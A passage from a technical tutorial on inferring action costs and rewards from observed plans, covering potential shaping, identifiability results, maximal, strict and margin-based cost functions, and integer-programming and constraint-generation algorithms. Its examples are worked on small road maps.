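Changed costs or a second driver with different tastes could also explain the conflict. The observer can look up the dates and drivers of the conflicting plans, which is much easier for two trips than for two thousand. If trips from the same day or by the same driver also conflict, neither explanation is enough.

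The model may be missing a feature of the situation. If the driver going to B had a parcel to leave at C, the direct road was not an alternative. Adding the delivery to the goal removes the inequality AC + CB ≤ AB, which resolves the conflict. If the cost of a road depends on the time of day, the observer can split A–B into two actions, one for rush hour and one for the rest of the day, and learn a cost for each.

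Enough changes like these can resolve any conflict between trips. In the extreme case, every trip has its own set of actions, which defeats the purpose of a common cost function. The observer therefore needs evidence for each change besides the conflict it removes, such as a delivery record or a traffic log.

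## Choosing among the cost functions that fit

When one cost function satisfies all the inequalities, many others do too. Some lead a planner to the same route on every trip, so it makes no difference which one the observer picks. Others agree on the observed trips but give different routes on new trips, so the observer needs a reason to prefer one.

### Changes that leave every choice of route the same

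Two kinds of change to the costs leave the ranking of plans the same. The first multiplies every cost by the same positive number. The second assigns a number to each place, then adds to each road's cost the number at the road's end and subtracts the number at its start. For example, if B gets 1 and the other places get 0, each road into B costs 1 more and each road out of B costs 1 less. The table doubles the hidden costs of the small map and then applies this shift of 1 at B.

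| Road | Hidden cost | Doubled | Doubled, then B shifted by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B–C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A–C | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| B–D | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| C–D | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For a driver who passes through B, the shift adds 1 to the cost on the way in and subtracts 1 on the way out. The two routes from A to C therefore still cost 4 and 6, and the three routes from A to D still cost 6, 8 and 10. Every route that starts at B costs 1 less, so their order doesn't change either.

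In general, let k be the multiplier and Φ(x) the number attached to state x. An action that leads from x to y gets the new cost

c′ = k·c + Φ(y) − Φ(x).

Along a plan, the number for each state in the middle is added once and subtracted once, which leaves

c′(π) = k·c(π) + Φ(end) − Φ(start).

All routes for the same trip have the same start and end, so the shift changes their costs by the same amount. The only limit is that costs must stay positive. For example, after doubling, B cannot shift by 2, because B–C would then cost 0.

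Adding differences of this kind is called potential shaping. With a discount factor γ, the term added to the reward is γΦ(y) − Φ(x). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that neither potential shaping nor positive scaling changes which policies are optimal in a Markov decision process. They also proved that any other change to the rewards can lead to a worse policy, unless more is known about the decision problem.

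Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of a change that does. A cyclist loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 at the goal. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal but subtracts nothing for moves away from it. The cyclist can now earn 2 points by going forward, lose 1 by going back, and repeat this forever. Klassen cites a real case from 1998, in which a program learning to ride a bicycle went in circles around its starting point. Potential shaping avoids this by also subtracting 3 points for each move away from the goal.

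The small map has five costs, and shifting the places allows three of them to vary freely. (There are four places, but adding the same number to all four changes nothing.) What remains is how much the driver saves by avoiding each of the two longer roads:

AC − (AB + BC) = 1,

BD − (BC + CD) = 2.

Shifts leave both savings unchanged, and scaling multiplies them by the same number. So even an observer who knew the driver's full ranking of routes could not work out the five costs. The driver's best routes on this map show only that neither saving is negative.

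### Actions that apply in many states

Each road on the small map starts at a single place, so the observer can shift each place separately. Most planning actions apply in many states, which leaves less freedom. Suppose the car may be carrying a parcel, so that each place corresponds to two states, one with the parcel and one without. The observer can't shift only the state in which the car is at B with the parcel, because A–B would then have to cost more with the parcel than without it, and an action has only one cost. The eight states would allow seven independent shifts if costs could differ from state to state, but with one cost per action there are only four, three for the places and one for carrying the parcel.

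The shift for the parcel raises the cost of picking it up and lowers the cost of handing it over by the same amount. NLOCM's mistake in Freecell was a shift of this kind, which moved the cost of picking up a card to putting it down.

The goal can rule out further shifts. If the goal is only to be at C, one plan may end with the parcel in the car and another without it. Shifting the parcel states would then favour one of these endings, so all the states in which a plan can end must have the same number. The version of the theorem in Klassen's slides sets this number to 0 when there is no discounting.

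An observer can also reduce the freedom by assuming that costs follow a pattern. Suppose the cost of each road on the small map is its known length times one unknown rate. If the two routes from A to C have different lengths, no shift fits the pattern, and the observer then knows every cost except the scale.

### Cost functions that fit but disagree later

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a precise test of when this kind of ambiguity is harmless. Let f(R) be the data that an observer would see if the true reward function were R, and let g(R) be what the observer wants to compute from it, such as the best route for the next trip. The ambiguity does no harm if

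f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. The same data can therefore be good enough for one purpose and too ambiguous for another.

For example, suppose an observer of the small map settles on these costs: 1 for A–B, B–C and C–D, 4 for A–C and 3 for B–D. The best route between any two places is the same as under the hidden costs, so the observer could not discover the error from trips on this map, however many there were. Now suppose B–C closes. Under the hidden costs, a driver going from A to D should take A–C–D, which costs 4, over A–B–D, which costs 5. Under the observer's costs, the driver should take A–B–D. The hidden costs give savings of 1 for avoiding A–C and 2 for avoiding B–D, while the observer's costs give 2 and 1. This difference matters only when the driver must use one of those two roads.

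Scaling and shifting would not cause a mistake when a road closes, because they preserve the ranking of the remaining routes. But they can cause one when someone changes a cost using outside information. A toll worth 1.5 units on A–B would raise the hidden cost of going through B to 3.5, so the driver would switch to the direct road, which costs 3. An observer who had learned the doubled costs and added 1.5 for the toll would expect no switch, because 5.5 is still less than 6. To predict the effect of a toll, the observer needs to know how much money one unit of learned cost is worth.

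Shifts matter when a cost changes by a percentage. If roadworks make A–B 80% more expensive, the hidden cost of going through B rises to 2.8, and the driver keeps using that route. With the costs in the last column of the table, A–B rises from 3 to 5.4, which brings the route's total cost to 6.4 and wrongly makes the direct road cheaper.

How much ambiguity is acceptable also depends on why someone wants the costs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a program that only has to imitate an agent can use preferences that differ from the agent's true ones, as long as they help it imitate. Someone who wants to understand the agent's motives needs the true preferences.

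### What behaviour can reveal about rewards

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions share the same optimal policies. The small map with D as the destination illustrates their result. Under the hidden costs, the lowest remaining cost to D is 3 from A, 2 from B and 1 from C. Each road on the best route costs exactly the amount by which it reduces the remaining cost. A–C reduces the remaining cost by 2 but costs 3, and B–D also reduces it by 2 but costs 4. Replacing these excesses of 1 and 2 with any other positive numbers leaves the best routes unchanged. The remaining costs can also change, as long as the road costs change with them.

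This result assumes that the observer knows what the agent does in every state and that the agent sometimes takes each of its optimal actions. An observer who sees only the agent's actual journeys learns less, because the reward in states the agent never visits can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make leaving the usual path worthwhile. Recorded plans usually give even less information, since a single plan can't show whether another would have been equally good.

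An agent that behaves somewhat randomly can reveal more about its costs than one that always makes the best choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that values variety in its choices, with weight λ, as well as reward. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the total value it can expect from taking that action. If the driver chose between the two routes from A to C in this way, with λ = 1, the route through B would be e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as the direct road, or 73% against 27%. The observer could work out from these frequencies that the direct road costs 1 unit more, whereas a driver who always took the cheaper route would reveal only that the direct road costs more.

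Even so, the observer can't recover the full reward function. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows λ, the discount factor γ, the agent's exact policy π and the probability T(s′ | s, a) of each outcome. They prove that for any choice of a value v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function explains the policy:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the sum is over the possible next states s′. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n free numbers, one per state, and varying them amounts to potential shaping. If λ is unknown, the scale is free as well, since doubling both λ and all the rewards gives the same behaviour.

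Skalse and colleagues reached a similar result for this kind of agent and for another common model of noisy choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that if two rewards produce the same policy and journeys, no estimation method can tell them apart from those journeys alone. It describes two conventions for choosing one reward, one from econometrics and one from machine learning.

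### Observing agents in different environments

A shift that leaves the policy unchanged in one environment may change it in another. Cao and colleagues consider two agents that share a reward function but have different discount factors or act in environments where the same actions have different outcomes. If the two settings differ enough, the two policies together determine the reward function up to a constant, because the v terms in the formula above depend on γ and T, so different values of v must cancel in both settings at once.

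Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a practical test. The observer arranges the discount factors and outcome probabilities in a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent columns. With n states and two experts, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, the value required. When the probabilities are estimated, the test needs a safety margin because small errors can change the rank.

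The test always fails when part of the state, such as the weather or the stock market, changes independently of the agent and the rest of the environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can then determine the reward, which is a serious limitation. But an observer may not need the full reward to predict behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that the environments already observed are sufficient exactly when watching an expert in the new one would reveal nothing more about the reward.

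In one experiment, an agent moves on a grid with 400 states while a randomly changing wind pushes it around. Observing more than four experts, each with a different wind pattern, revealed nothing more about the reward. The reward was still not fully determined, but the recovered reward led to the optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced. In a model of a firm's investments, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, yet two experts were enough to predict behaviour in a much more volatile market. The observer could recover the reward exactly by assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities, including the firm's output and its investment.

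Trips to different destinations on the same map don't count as different environments in this sense. Each road still leads to the same place, nothing is discounted, and a shift changes the cost of every route for a trip by the same amount, so no collection of such trips can remove the freedom to shift. New trips can still narrow the harmful part of the ambiguity. For example, a trip from A to D while B–C is closed would show whether the driver saves more by avoiding A–C or B–D.

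Knowing rewards "up to a constant" may also not be enough to determine the best plan. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the agent's best behaviour when it acts forever or for a fixed number of steps, but it can when plans for the same task have different lengths. If every road on the small map cost 2 more, the route from A to C through B would cost 6 and the direct road 5, so the driver's best route would change.

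Cao and colleagues also study deterministic environments, which are closer to classical planning. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps and may end anywhere, and the observer knows its policy at each step and the reward for each final state. In one example with three places and loops of two and three steps, seven steps are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. A shift would be noticeable here because it would make some final states more attractive than others, whereas a driver with a fixed destination cannot choose where to end.

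Results for agents that always choose optimally are weaker. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh had shown that watching an agent in several suitably chosen environments can determine the reward up to a constant and a scale, provided the reward depends only on the state.

Without such assumptions, rewards may not transfer at all. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that depend on both the action and where it leads. If the same action leads elsewhere in a new environment, the old data may provide no information about its reward there, because that outcome never occurred. Action costs avoid this particular problem, since an action in a planning task costs the same wherever it leads.

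### Ideal, maximal and strict cost functions

No amount of data determines the costs completely, so the observer needs a rule for choosing among the cost functions that fit. Morales and colleagues first count how many observed plans each cost function makes optimal. An ideal cost function makes all of them optimal. If none exists, they look for a maximal cost function, which makes as many optimal as possible. A maximal cost function always exists, but in extreme cases, such as when every plan has redundant actions, it may not make any plan optimal.

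A strict cost function makes as many observed plans as possible cost less than all their alternatives. Since costs are whole numbers, Morales and colleagues require each of these plans to cost at least 1 less than every alternative. Two different observed plans for the same task can't both meet this requirement, but both can be optimal under a maximal cost function if their costs are equal.

Morales and colleagues illustrate the difference with a map of six places and seven roads: A–B, B–D, A–C, C–D, C–E, E–F and D–F. One observed plan goes from A to D by A–B–D, and the other from A to F by A–C–E–F. If every road costs 1, the first plan costs 2, the same as its alternative A–C–D. The second costs 3, the same as A–B–D–F and A–C–D–F. Both observed plans are optimal, so these costs are ideal, but a planner using them could return any of the three alternatives instead.

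To make both plans strictly cheaper, the costs must satisfy

AB + BD + 1 ≤ AC + CD,

AC + CE + EF + 1 ≤ AB + BD + DF,

CE + EF + 1 ≤ CD + DF.

Adding the first two and cancelling gives

CE + EF + 2 ≤ CD + DF.

C–E and E–F cost at least 1 each, so C–D and D–F must together cost at least 4. If C–D and D–F cost 2 each and the other roads stay at 1, all three inequalities hold. The first plan then costs 2 and its alternative costs 3, while the second plan costs 3 and its alternatives cost 4 and 5. The total cost of the seven roads rises from 7 to 9, the lowest possible total.

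An observer who uses a strict cost function assumes that the routes the agent didn't take were worse. A single trip is little evidence of this, because a driver who is indifferent between two routes still has to take one of them. The strict cost function would then rule out a route that the driver is willing to take. Repeated trips are better evidence. A driver who picked at random between A–B–D and A–C–D would have only about a one in a thousand chance of taking A–B–D on all of ten trips.

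An observer who uses a maximal cost function treats all the plans as equally reliable and considers only how many fail to be optimal, not how far their costs exceed the optimum. The rule doesn't always select a single cost function. In the three-place conflict, the observer can make either trip optimal but not both, and the smallest suitable action costs add up to 5 in each case.

### The smallest total and the smallest change

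When several cost functions make the same number of plans optimal, Morales and colleagues choose the one with the smallest total cost over all actions. This rule fixes the scale and usually the shifts. On the small map, after the single trip from A to C, the rule gives the costs the observer first proposed, 2 for A–C and 1 for every other road.

Under this rule, an observer assigns each action a low cost until some plan shows that the cost must be higher. This is risky when the agent had a reason to avoid an action. The rule gave B–D a cost of 1, which led to the wrong route to D. A more cautious observer could assign a high cost to roads that no driver has used, so that new plans would mostly follow familiar roads. But a good road may be unused because no driver needed to go that way.

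The smallest total also depends on how the map divides roads into actions, even when the driver's behaviour is the same. If A–C is a single action, it gets a cost of 2 and ties with the route through B. If the map divides the same road into three actions, each must cost at least 1, so the direct route costs 3 and the tie disappears.

An observer who already has rough costs can start from those. Morales and colleagues call this a refinement task. They still make as many plans as possible optimal (or strictly cheaper than their alternatives), but then minimise the total change from the existing costs:

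Σₐ |c(a) − c̄(a)|,

where c̄(a) is the existing cost of action a. In their six-place example with existing costs, it is enough to lower A–C and E–F by 1 each to make both plans optimal. To make the plans strictly cheaper than their alternatives, they lower C–E and E–F and raise D–F to 2.

Suppose a navigation service has estimated costs of 2 for A–B and B–C, 3 for A–C, 4 for B–D and 1 for C–D. The route from A to C through B then costs 4 and the direct road costs 3, but the driver goes through B. Lowering A–B by 1, lowering B–C by 1 or raising A–C by 1 would each make the driver's route optimal. These changes are equally small, so we can't tell from the rule which estimate was wrong. B–D and C–D keep their estimated costs. If the estimates are reasonably accurate, this is clearly better than setting both to 1. The estimates also set the scale of the costs, for example in minutes.

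Minimising the sum of the absolute changes suits an observer who thinks that most of the estimates are right and a few are wrong. An observer who thinks they are all slightly off could instead minimise the sum of the squared changes, which in this example would lower A–B and B–C by a third each and raise A–C by a third. Both measures treat a change from 1 to 2 the same as a change from 100 to 101, which may not suit driving times. But in the savings plans, where costs are based on logarithms, a change of 1 always multiplies or divides the likelihood by about 2.7.

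### Larger margins for more different plans

Under a strict cost function, every alternative costs at least 1 more than the observed plan. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) require a larger difference, or margin, for alternatives less like the observed plan. They developed the method for mobile robots, whose designers often find it easier to demonstrate a good path than to specify what each kind of terrain should cost.

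The cost of a piece of terrain is a weighted sum of its features, such as slope and vegetation, and the program learns the weights w. In terms of plan costs, the requirement for an observed plan π and each alternative π′ is

c(π) + L(π′) ≤ c(π′) + ζ.

L(π′) measures how different the alternative is, for example by counting the places it visits that the observed plan doesn't. The slack ζ, which is at least 0, allows the observed plan to miss its margin at a penalty, so a few poor demonstrations don't make the problem impossible. In its simplest form, the method minimises

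½‖w‖² + P × (average slack),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and P sets the penalty. The first term is needed because a margin has no meaning without a fixed scale. Doubling all the costs doubles the difference between any two plans, so the program could otherwise reach any margin just by using larger numbers.

On the six-place map, A–C–D visits one place that A–B–D doesn't, so its margin is 1. For the trip to F, A–C–D–F visits one place that the observed plan doesn't (D), but A–B–D–F visits two (B and D), so A–B–D–F must cost at least 2 more than the observed plan. With a separate weight for each road, no slack and a minimum cost of 1, the method gives C–D a cost of 2 and D–F a cost of 3, whereas the strict cost function gave both a cost of 2. D–F costs more only because A–B–D–F looks less like the observed route.

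An observer who uses this rule therefore assumes that the agent likes a plan less the more it differs from the one it chose. This is reasonable for a robot that should stay close to a demonstrated path, but less so for a driver choosing between two motorways to the same city, which may share no roads and take almost the same time. Rawat and Rust report a similar criticism, that margin methods treat the observed behaviour as a clear "winner" over every alternative.

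Ratliff and colleagues tested their method by giving it different example paths across the same terrain, including one that kept to the roads and another that took a more hidden route. In each case, paths planned with the learned costs on another part of the map followed the style of the example. They compared the paths by eye to check whether the robot behaved as intended. Cao and colleagues note that Ratliff and colleagues did not try to recover the true reward.

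### Using a prior distribution

A Bayesian observer keeps all the cost functions that fit and gives each one a probability. The observer starts with a prior distribution, which is the probability it gives each cost function before seeing any plans, and rules out the cost functions under which the observed plans are not optimal.

Suppose each road on the small map is equally likely to cost 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, independently of the others. There are 125 combinations of costs for A–B, B–C and A–C, and 20 of them make the trip through B optimal. A–C costs 5 in half of those 20. For a trip from A to D, the route A–B–D has the lowest cost in about 71% of cases, ties with A–B–C–D in 13% and costs more in 16%. The most likely prediction is still wrong, but the observer now knows that it is far from certain. The error comes from the prior, which gives B–D the same distribution of costs as every other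 road. An observer who took the distances on the map into account might have avoided this error.

Several of the earlier rules amount to choosing the most probable cost function under a particular prior. The cost function with the smallest total cost is the most probable if each additional unit of cost makes a function less likely by the same factor. Choosing the smallest change from existing estimates corresponds to a prior that falls off equally on both sides of them. Ratliff and colleagues suggest keeping the weights close to a prior belief, or adding known facts as constraints, such as that one area costs at least twice as much as another. These choices are easier to defend when someone can explain why the prior suits the agent.

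The observer can also average the cost functions that fit. In the example above, the averages are 1.75 for A–B and B–C, 4.25 for A–C and 3 for each of the roads to D. Observed plans that are optimal under each of the cost functions are also optimal under the average, because the inequalities only compare sums. Lazzati and Metelli use a related idea for rewards, choosing the centroid, or average, of a set of rewards that explain the behaviour.

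Other recent work also adds assumptions or looks for choices that are safe despite the ambiguity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour rewards with few non-zero entries or a simple overall structure. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) concerns robustness when the data leave several rewards possible. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a minimax approach to guard against the worst case when learned rewards are used elsewhere.

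Rolland and colleagues list margin and Bayesian methods among the common ways to pick one reward from those that fit, and note that none of them guarantees the true one. When the plans don't determine a cost, its value depends on the rule used to choose among the cost functions that fit, so an observer can try several rules and see which predictions change. On the small map, the costs with the smallest total predict that the driver will go from A to D along B–D. The refined estimates give A–B–D a higher total cost than the driver's real route through B and C, because the navigation service's estimate for B–D happened to be right.

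## Computing the costs

On the small map, the observer can list every alternative and work out the costs by hand. In larger problems, some observed plans may conflict, so a program must choose which to give up. Most tasks also have far too many alternatives to list. Morales and colleagues wrote an algorithm, LACFIPᵏ, that deals with both difficulties. The k is the number of alternatives it considers for each observed plan.

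### The steps of LACFIPᵏ

LACFIPᵏ takes the observed plans with their tasks, the type of cost function wanted, and k. It then works as follows.

1. Select the relevant actions, which are those that can affect whether an observed plan is optimal.
2. Generate up to k alternatives for each observed plan, and build an integer program with an inequality for each alternative.
3. Solve the program to find Q, the largest number of observed plans that one cost function can make optimal.
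4. Add the condition that exactly Q plans are optimal.
5. Solve the program again, this time for the smallest total cost.
6. Give each remaining action a cost of 1.

The alternatives come from SymK, a top-k planner, which returns the k lowest-cost plans for a task instead of just one. SymK needs action costs to rank plans, but the observer doesn't have any yet. If every action has a provisional cost of 1, SymK returns the k shortest plans.

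For the driver's trip from A to C, the relevant actions are A–B, B–C and A–C. The program leaves out B–D and C–D, which get their cost of 1 in step 6.

LACFIPᵏ solves the program twice because making one more plan optimal takes priority over keeping the total cost low. If a single program maximised the number of optimal plans minus the total cost, raising A–C from 1 to 2 would not improve the result, because both quantities would increase by one.

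### How the program gives up a plan

The program has three kinds of variables:

- c(a), a whole number of at least 1, is the cost of action a.
- z(π, π′) is 0 or 1. It can be 1 only if the observed plan π costs no more than its alternative π′.
- x(π) is 0 or 1. It can be 1 only if π costs no more than any of its listed alternatives.

With N(π) for the number of alternatives listed for π, the program is to maximise

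ω₁ Σ x(π) − ω₂ Σ c(a)

subject to

c(π) ≤ c(π′) + M(1 − z(π, π′)) for every π and π′,

N(π) − Σ z(π, π′) ≤ M(1 − x(π)) for every π.

The weights ω₁ and ω₂ are 1 and 0 in step 3, and 0 and 1 in step 5.

M is a large constant that switches inequalities off. When z is 1, the term with M disappears, leaving c(π) ≤ c(π′). When z is 0, the right-hand side grows by M, so the inequality holds whatever the costs are. The second constraint works the same way. If every z for a plan is 1, the left-hand side is 0 and x can be 1. If any z is 0, the left-hand side is positive and x must be 0.

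The two conflicting trips on the three-place map show how large M has to be. Their inequalities become

AC + CB ≤ AB + M(1 − z₁),

AB + BC ≤ AC + M(1 − z₂).

Suppose the program keeps the first inequality and switches off the second. Adding the two then gives CB + BC ≤ M, and since each road costs at least 1, M must be at least 2. The program finds that one of the trips can be optimal when M = 2, but wrongly finds that neither can when M = 1.

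A very large M causes a different error. Solvers work with rounded numbers and typically accept 0.999999 as 1. If M is a million, a z of 0.999999 adds 1 to the right-hand side, so the program could count a plan as optimal when it costs 1 more than an alternative. A sensible value for M is the highest cost an action might need multiplied by the number of actions in the longest observed plan, provided this product is at least the number of alternatives per plan.

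The z variables aren't necessary. The program could put x(π) directly into the first constraint, which would switch all the inequalities for a plan on or off together without changing the best solution. With 1,000 observed plans and 10,000 alternatives for each, this would remove up to 10 million variables but leave the 10 million inequalities.

Small changes to the program produce the other types of solution. For a strict cost function, Morales and colleagues add 1 to the left-hand side of the first constraint. To refine existing costs c̄, they add a variable δ(a) for each action, with

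c(a) − c̄(a) ≤ δ(a),

c̄(a) − c(a) ≤ δ(a).

Step 5 then minimises the sum of the δ(a) values instead of the total cost. This makes each δ(a) equal to the absolute change in a's cost.

### What goes wrong when alternatives are missing

Morales and colleagues prove that LACFIPᵏ finds a maximal cost function with the smallest possible total if it considers every alternative (k = ∞). They show that the two passes handle the two goals in the right order, and that x(π) can be 1 only when π is optimal. With a finite k, the algorithm may still find the best solution, but x(π) = 1 means only that π costs no more than the alternatives on the list.

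If the list omits even one alternative, the program can count a plan as optimal when it isn't. Suppose the observer of the small map has recorded only the trip A–B–C–D, and k is 1. If the list contains A–C–D, the program raises A–C to 2. B–D appears in neither plan, so it gets a cost of 1. The missing route A–B–D then costs 2, while the driver's route costs 3. If the list contains A–B–D instead, B–D rises to 2 and A–C gets a cost of 1, so the missing route A–C–D costs 2. With k = 2, A–C and B–D both rise to 2, and all three routes cost 3.

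Real tasks have far more alternatives than any program can list. In one of Morales and colleagues' test domains, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10 by 10 grid. There are about 4 × 10¹⁹ ways to go from one corner of such a grid to the opposite corner without visiting a position twice, according to *Self-avoiding walks* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A program that listed a million a second would need 1.3 million years to list them all. The largest k in the experiments was 10,000.

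Enlarging the grid slightly, to 11 positions on each side, multiplies the number of paths by about 38,000. The number of paths across an L by L square grows as a constant raised to the power L², according to *Self-avoiding walks and polygons crossing a domain on the square and hexagonal lattices* (2022).

Most of these paths take long detours and are unlikely to have a lower cost than a direct route. But there are also too many direct routes. A shortest path between opposite corners has nine moves in one direction and nine in the other, in any order, so there are 48,620 of them. A list of the 10,000 shortest plans would leave out almost four fifths of these, and the planner has no basis for choosing which to include.

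An incomplete list of alternatives can make Q too high but never too low, because each missing alternative leaves out a restriction on the costs. The observer can check Q by solving each task again under the learned costs and counting the observed plans that are optimal. If the count equals Q, the cost function is maximal and has the smallest possible total, even if the list was incomplete. If the count is lower, the planner has found some of the missing alternatives.

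### Adding alternatives only when they matter

Constraint generation turns this check into an algorithm. It starts with no inequalities and adds one only when a planner finds a plan that is cheaper than an observed plan:

1. Compute the costs from the inequalities on the list. At first there are none, so every action costs 1.
2. Solve every task under these costs.
3. Wherever the planner finds a plan cheaper than the observed one, add the inequality for that plan and return to step 1.
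4. Stop when the planner finds no cheaper plan for any task.

When every road costs 1, the planner returns the direct road for the driver's trip from A to C. That road costs 1, while the observed plan through B costs 2. The observer therefore adds the inequality AB + BC ≤ AC, and minimising the total cost under it raises the cost of A–C to 2. The planner then finds no plan that costs less than 2, so the algorithm stops after adding one inequality.

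Suppose the observer then adds the trip A–B–C–D, which costs 3. The planner finds that A–B–D costs only 2. Adding the inequality BC + CD ≤ BD raises the cost of B–D to 2, and the planner's next run finds no route that costs less than 3. The observer doesn't need an inequality for A–C–D, because the one for the direct road already covers it.

The algorithm always terminates. The current costs satisfy every inequality on the list but violate the inequality for any lower-cost plan the planner finds, so that plan must be new. The lowest-cost plan is always simple, and each task has only finitely many simple plans, so the list can't grow forever. In the worst case the planner might have to find all of them, but in practice a small share of the alternatives is usually enough to determine the costs.

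Each round runs the planner once for every task and solves the program once. On a road map, planning is fast because the planner only has to find a shortest path. In other domains, finding an optimal plan can be slow, but the algorithm needs a planner that guarantees optimal plans. Without that guarantee, the planner could miss a lower-cost alternative, and the algorithm could stop too early.

The algorithm needs only a small change to handle conflicting plans. The program keeps its x variables, and the planner solves only the tasks whose plans the program currently counts as optimal. Q can fall from round to round but never rise. When the algorithm stops, every plan the program counts as optimal really is optimal, and no cost function could make more of the observed plans optimal. For a strict cost function, the observer should have the planner return the two lowest-cost plans, since the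 lowest-cost plan may be the observed plan itself.

An observer can also combine the two methods by starting with a short list of plans from a top-k planner and then adding any plans the list missed. This avoids using the first rounds to find obvious alternatives. An observer who runs out of time before finishing still has a cost function and knows which observed plans are not optimal under it.

### Earthquakes, tolls and inverse optimisation

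Researchers were solving problems of this kind long before anyone applied the idea to planning. Burton and Toint's *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem* (1992) grew out of seismology. As Ahuja and Orlin explain in *Inverse Optimization* (2001), geologists divide a region of the Earth into square cells and treat the time a seismic wave takes to pass between neighbouring cells as the cost of moving between them. They have only rough estimates of these times, but they can record when the waves from an earthquake arrive at observation stations. If the waves take the fastest path, the geologists can correct their estimates until the observed paths are the fastest under those estimates.

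This is the refinement task of Morales and colleagues, applied to a network and with a different measure of change. Burton and Toint minimised the sum of the squared changes, using a standard method for quadratic programs. *The Restricted Inverse Optimal Value Problem on Shortest Path under l_∞ Norm* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and describes a later method for minimising the sum of the absolute changes. It uses a shortest-path algorithm to find new routes as it needs them and adds each one to the program as a column. This is equivalent to constraint generation on the program's dual, a related linear program in which the original's variables become inequalities and its inequalities become variables.

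Ahuja and Orlin treat shortest paths as one case of inverse optimisation, which means finding the smallest change to the costs that would make a given solution the best one. They prove that the inverse of a linear program is itself a linear program, whether the observer minimises the total change or the largest single change.

They also show that, under mild conditions, if a fast algorithm finds the best solution for any given costs, then a fast algorithm exists for the inverse problem as well. The proof uses the ellipsoid method, which keeps a region known to contain suitable costs and tests the costs at its centre. If those costs fail, replanning finds a violated inequality, as in constraint generation, and that inequality rules out part of the region. The number of tests depends on the number of actions and not on the number of alternatives, so the method can in principle handle even 4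 × 10¹⁹ paths. However, it is slow in practice. The result also assumes that the observer wants a given set of plans to be optimal, so it does not cover choosing which plans to give up.

Inverse optimisation can also be used to set costs instead of learning them. In an example from Ahuja and Orlin, each driver takes the route that is best for them, and the resulting traffic is worse overall than it could be. A transport planner can add tolls until the drivers' own choices produce the best overall traffic. Ahmadian, Bhaskar and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithms for Inverse Optimization Problems*, call this use "solution imposition" and distinguish it from estimating unknown quantities. The mathematics is the same, but an observer can be wrong about a driver's costs, while any tolls that produce the intended traffic are correct. The planner can choose among them by expense alone.

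### One number for each place

On a road map, the observer can avoid listing routes altogether. Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Varga (2022), in *Inverse optimization problems with multiple weight functions*, state the condition that makes this possible. A route is optimal exactly when there is a number Φ(v) for each place v such that

Φ(v) − Φ(u) ≤ c(u, v) for every road from u to v,

Φ(v) − Φ(u) = c(u, v) for every road on the route.

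Φ(v) can be the lowest cost of reaching v from the start. The inequality then means that a road can't lead to a place more cheaply than the cheapest way of getting there. To see why the condition works, add up the inequalities along any route from the start s to the destination t. The numbers for the places in between cancel, which leaves

Φ(t) − Φ(s) ≤ cost of the route.

On the observed route, every step is an equality, so the route costs exactly Φ(t) − Φ(s) and no other route can cost less.

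After the driver's trip from A to C, the learned costs were 2 for A–C and 1 for every other road. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 2 for A, B, C and D satisfy the condition and define a shift that leaves the ranking of routes unchanged. Subtracting Φ(v) − Φ(u) from the cost of each road from u to v gives A–B and B–C a cost of 0 and leaves no road with a negative cost, so the driver's route must be one of the cheapest. Researchers call these shifted costs reduced costs.

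The 10 by 10 grid has 100 positions and 360 possible moves between neighbours. Trips from the same start can share their numbers, so the observer needs 100 numbers and 360 constraints to cover all of them. Without this method, a single trip between corners would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ inequalities. Even with trips from every position, the program has only 10,000 numbers and 36,000 constraints.

The same idea works when plans conflict. For each observed plan π from s to t, the program replaces the equalities with

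c(π) ≤ Φ(t) − Φ(s) + M(1 − x(π)),

and maximises the sum of the x(π) as before. This version needs one variable with the value 0 or 1 for each observed plan, and it has no k. It takes every alternative into account, so its solution is a true maximal cost function. For a grid of this size, it seems clearly better than a list of 10,000 alternatives. On a road map with a million places and trips from 10,000 different starts, it would need 10 billion numbers, and constraint generation would again be more practical.

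Most planning tasks are also too large for this method, because it needs a number for each state rather than each place. A task with 100 facts can have more than 10³⁰ states. An action adds a constraint for every state in which it applies, and if the goal allows the plan to end in several states, the observed plan's inequality must hold for each of them. An observer could still use the method on small tasks, or use it to check LACFIPᵏ's answers on them.

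### The smallest change that makes a route optimal

For a single route, the smallest total change in costs that makes it optimal equals the route's cost minus that of the cheapest route. Bérczi and colleagues credit this formula to Hajdu, and the observer can use it without solving an optimization program.

The navigation service had earlier estimated costs of 2 each for A–B and B–C, and 3 for A–C. Under those estimates, the driver's route through B cost 4, which is 1 more than the direct road. The formula confirms that no change smaller than 1 could have made the driver's route optimal.

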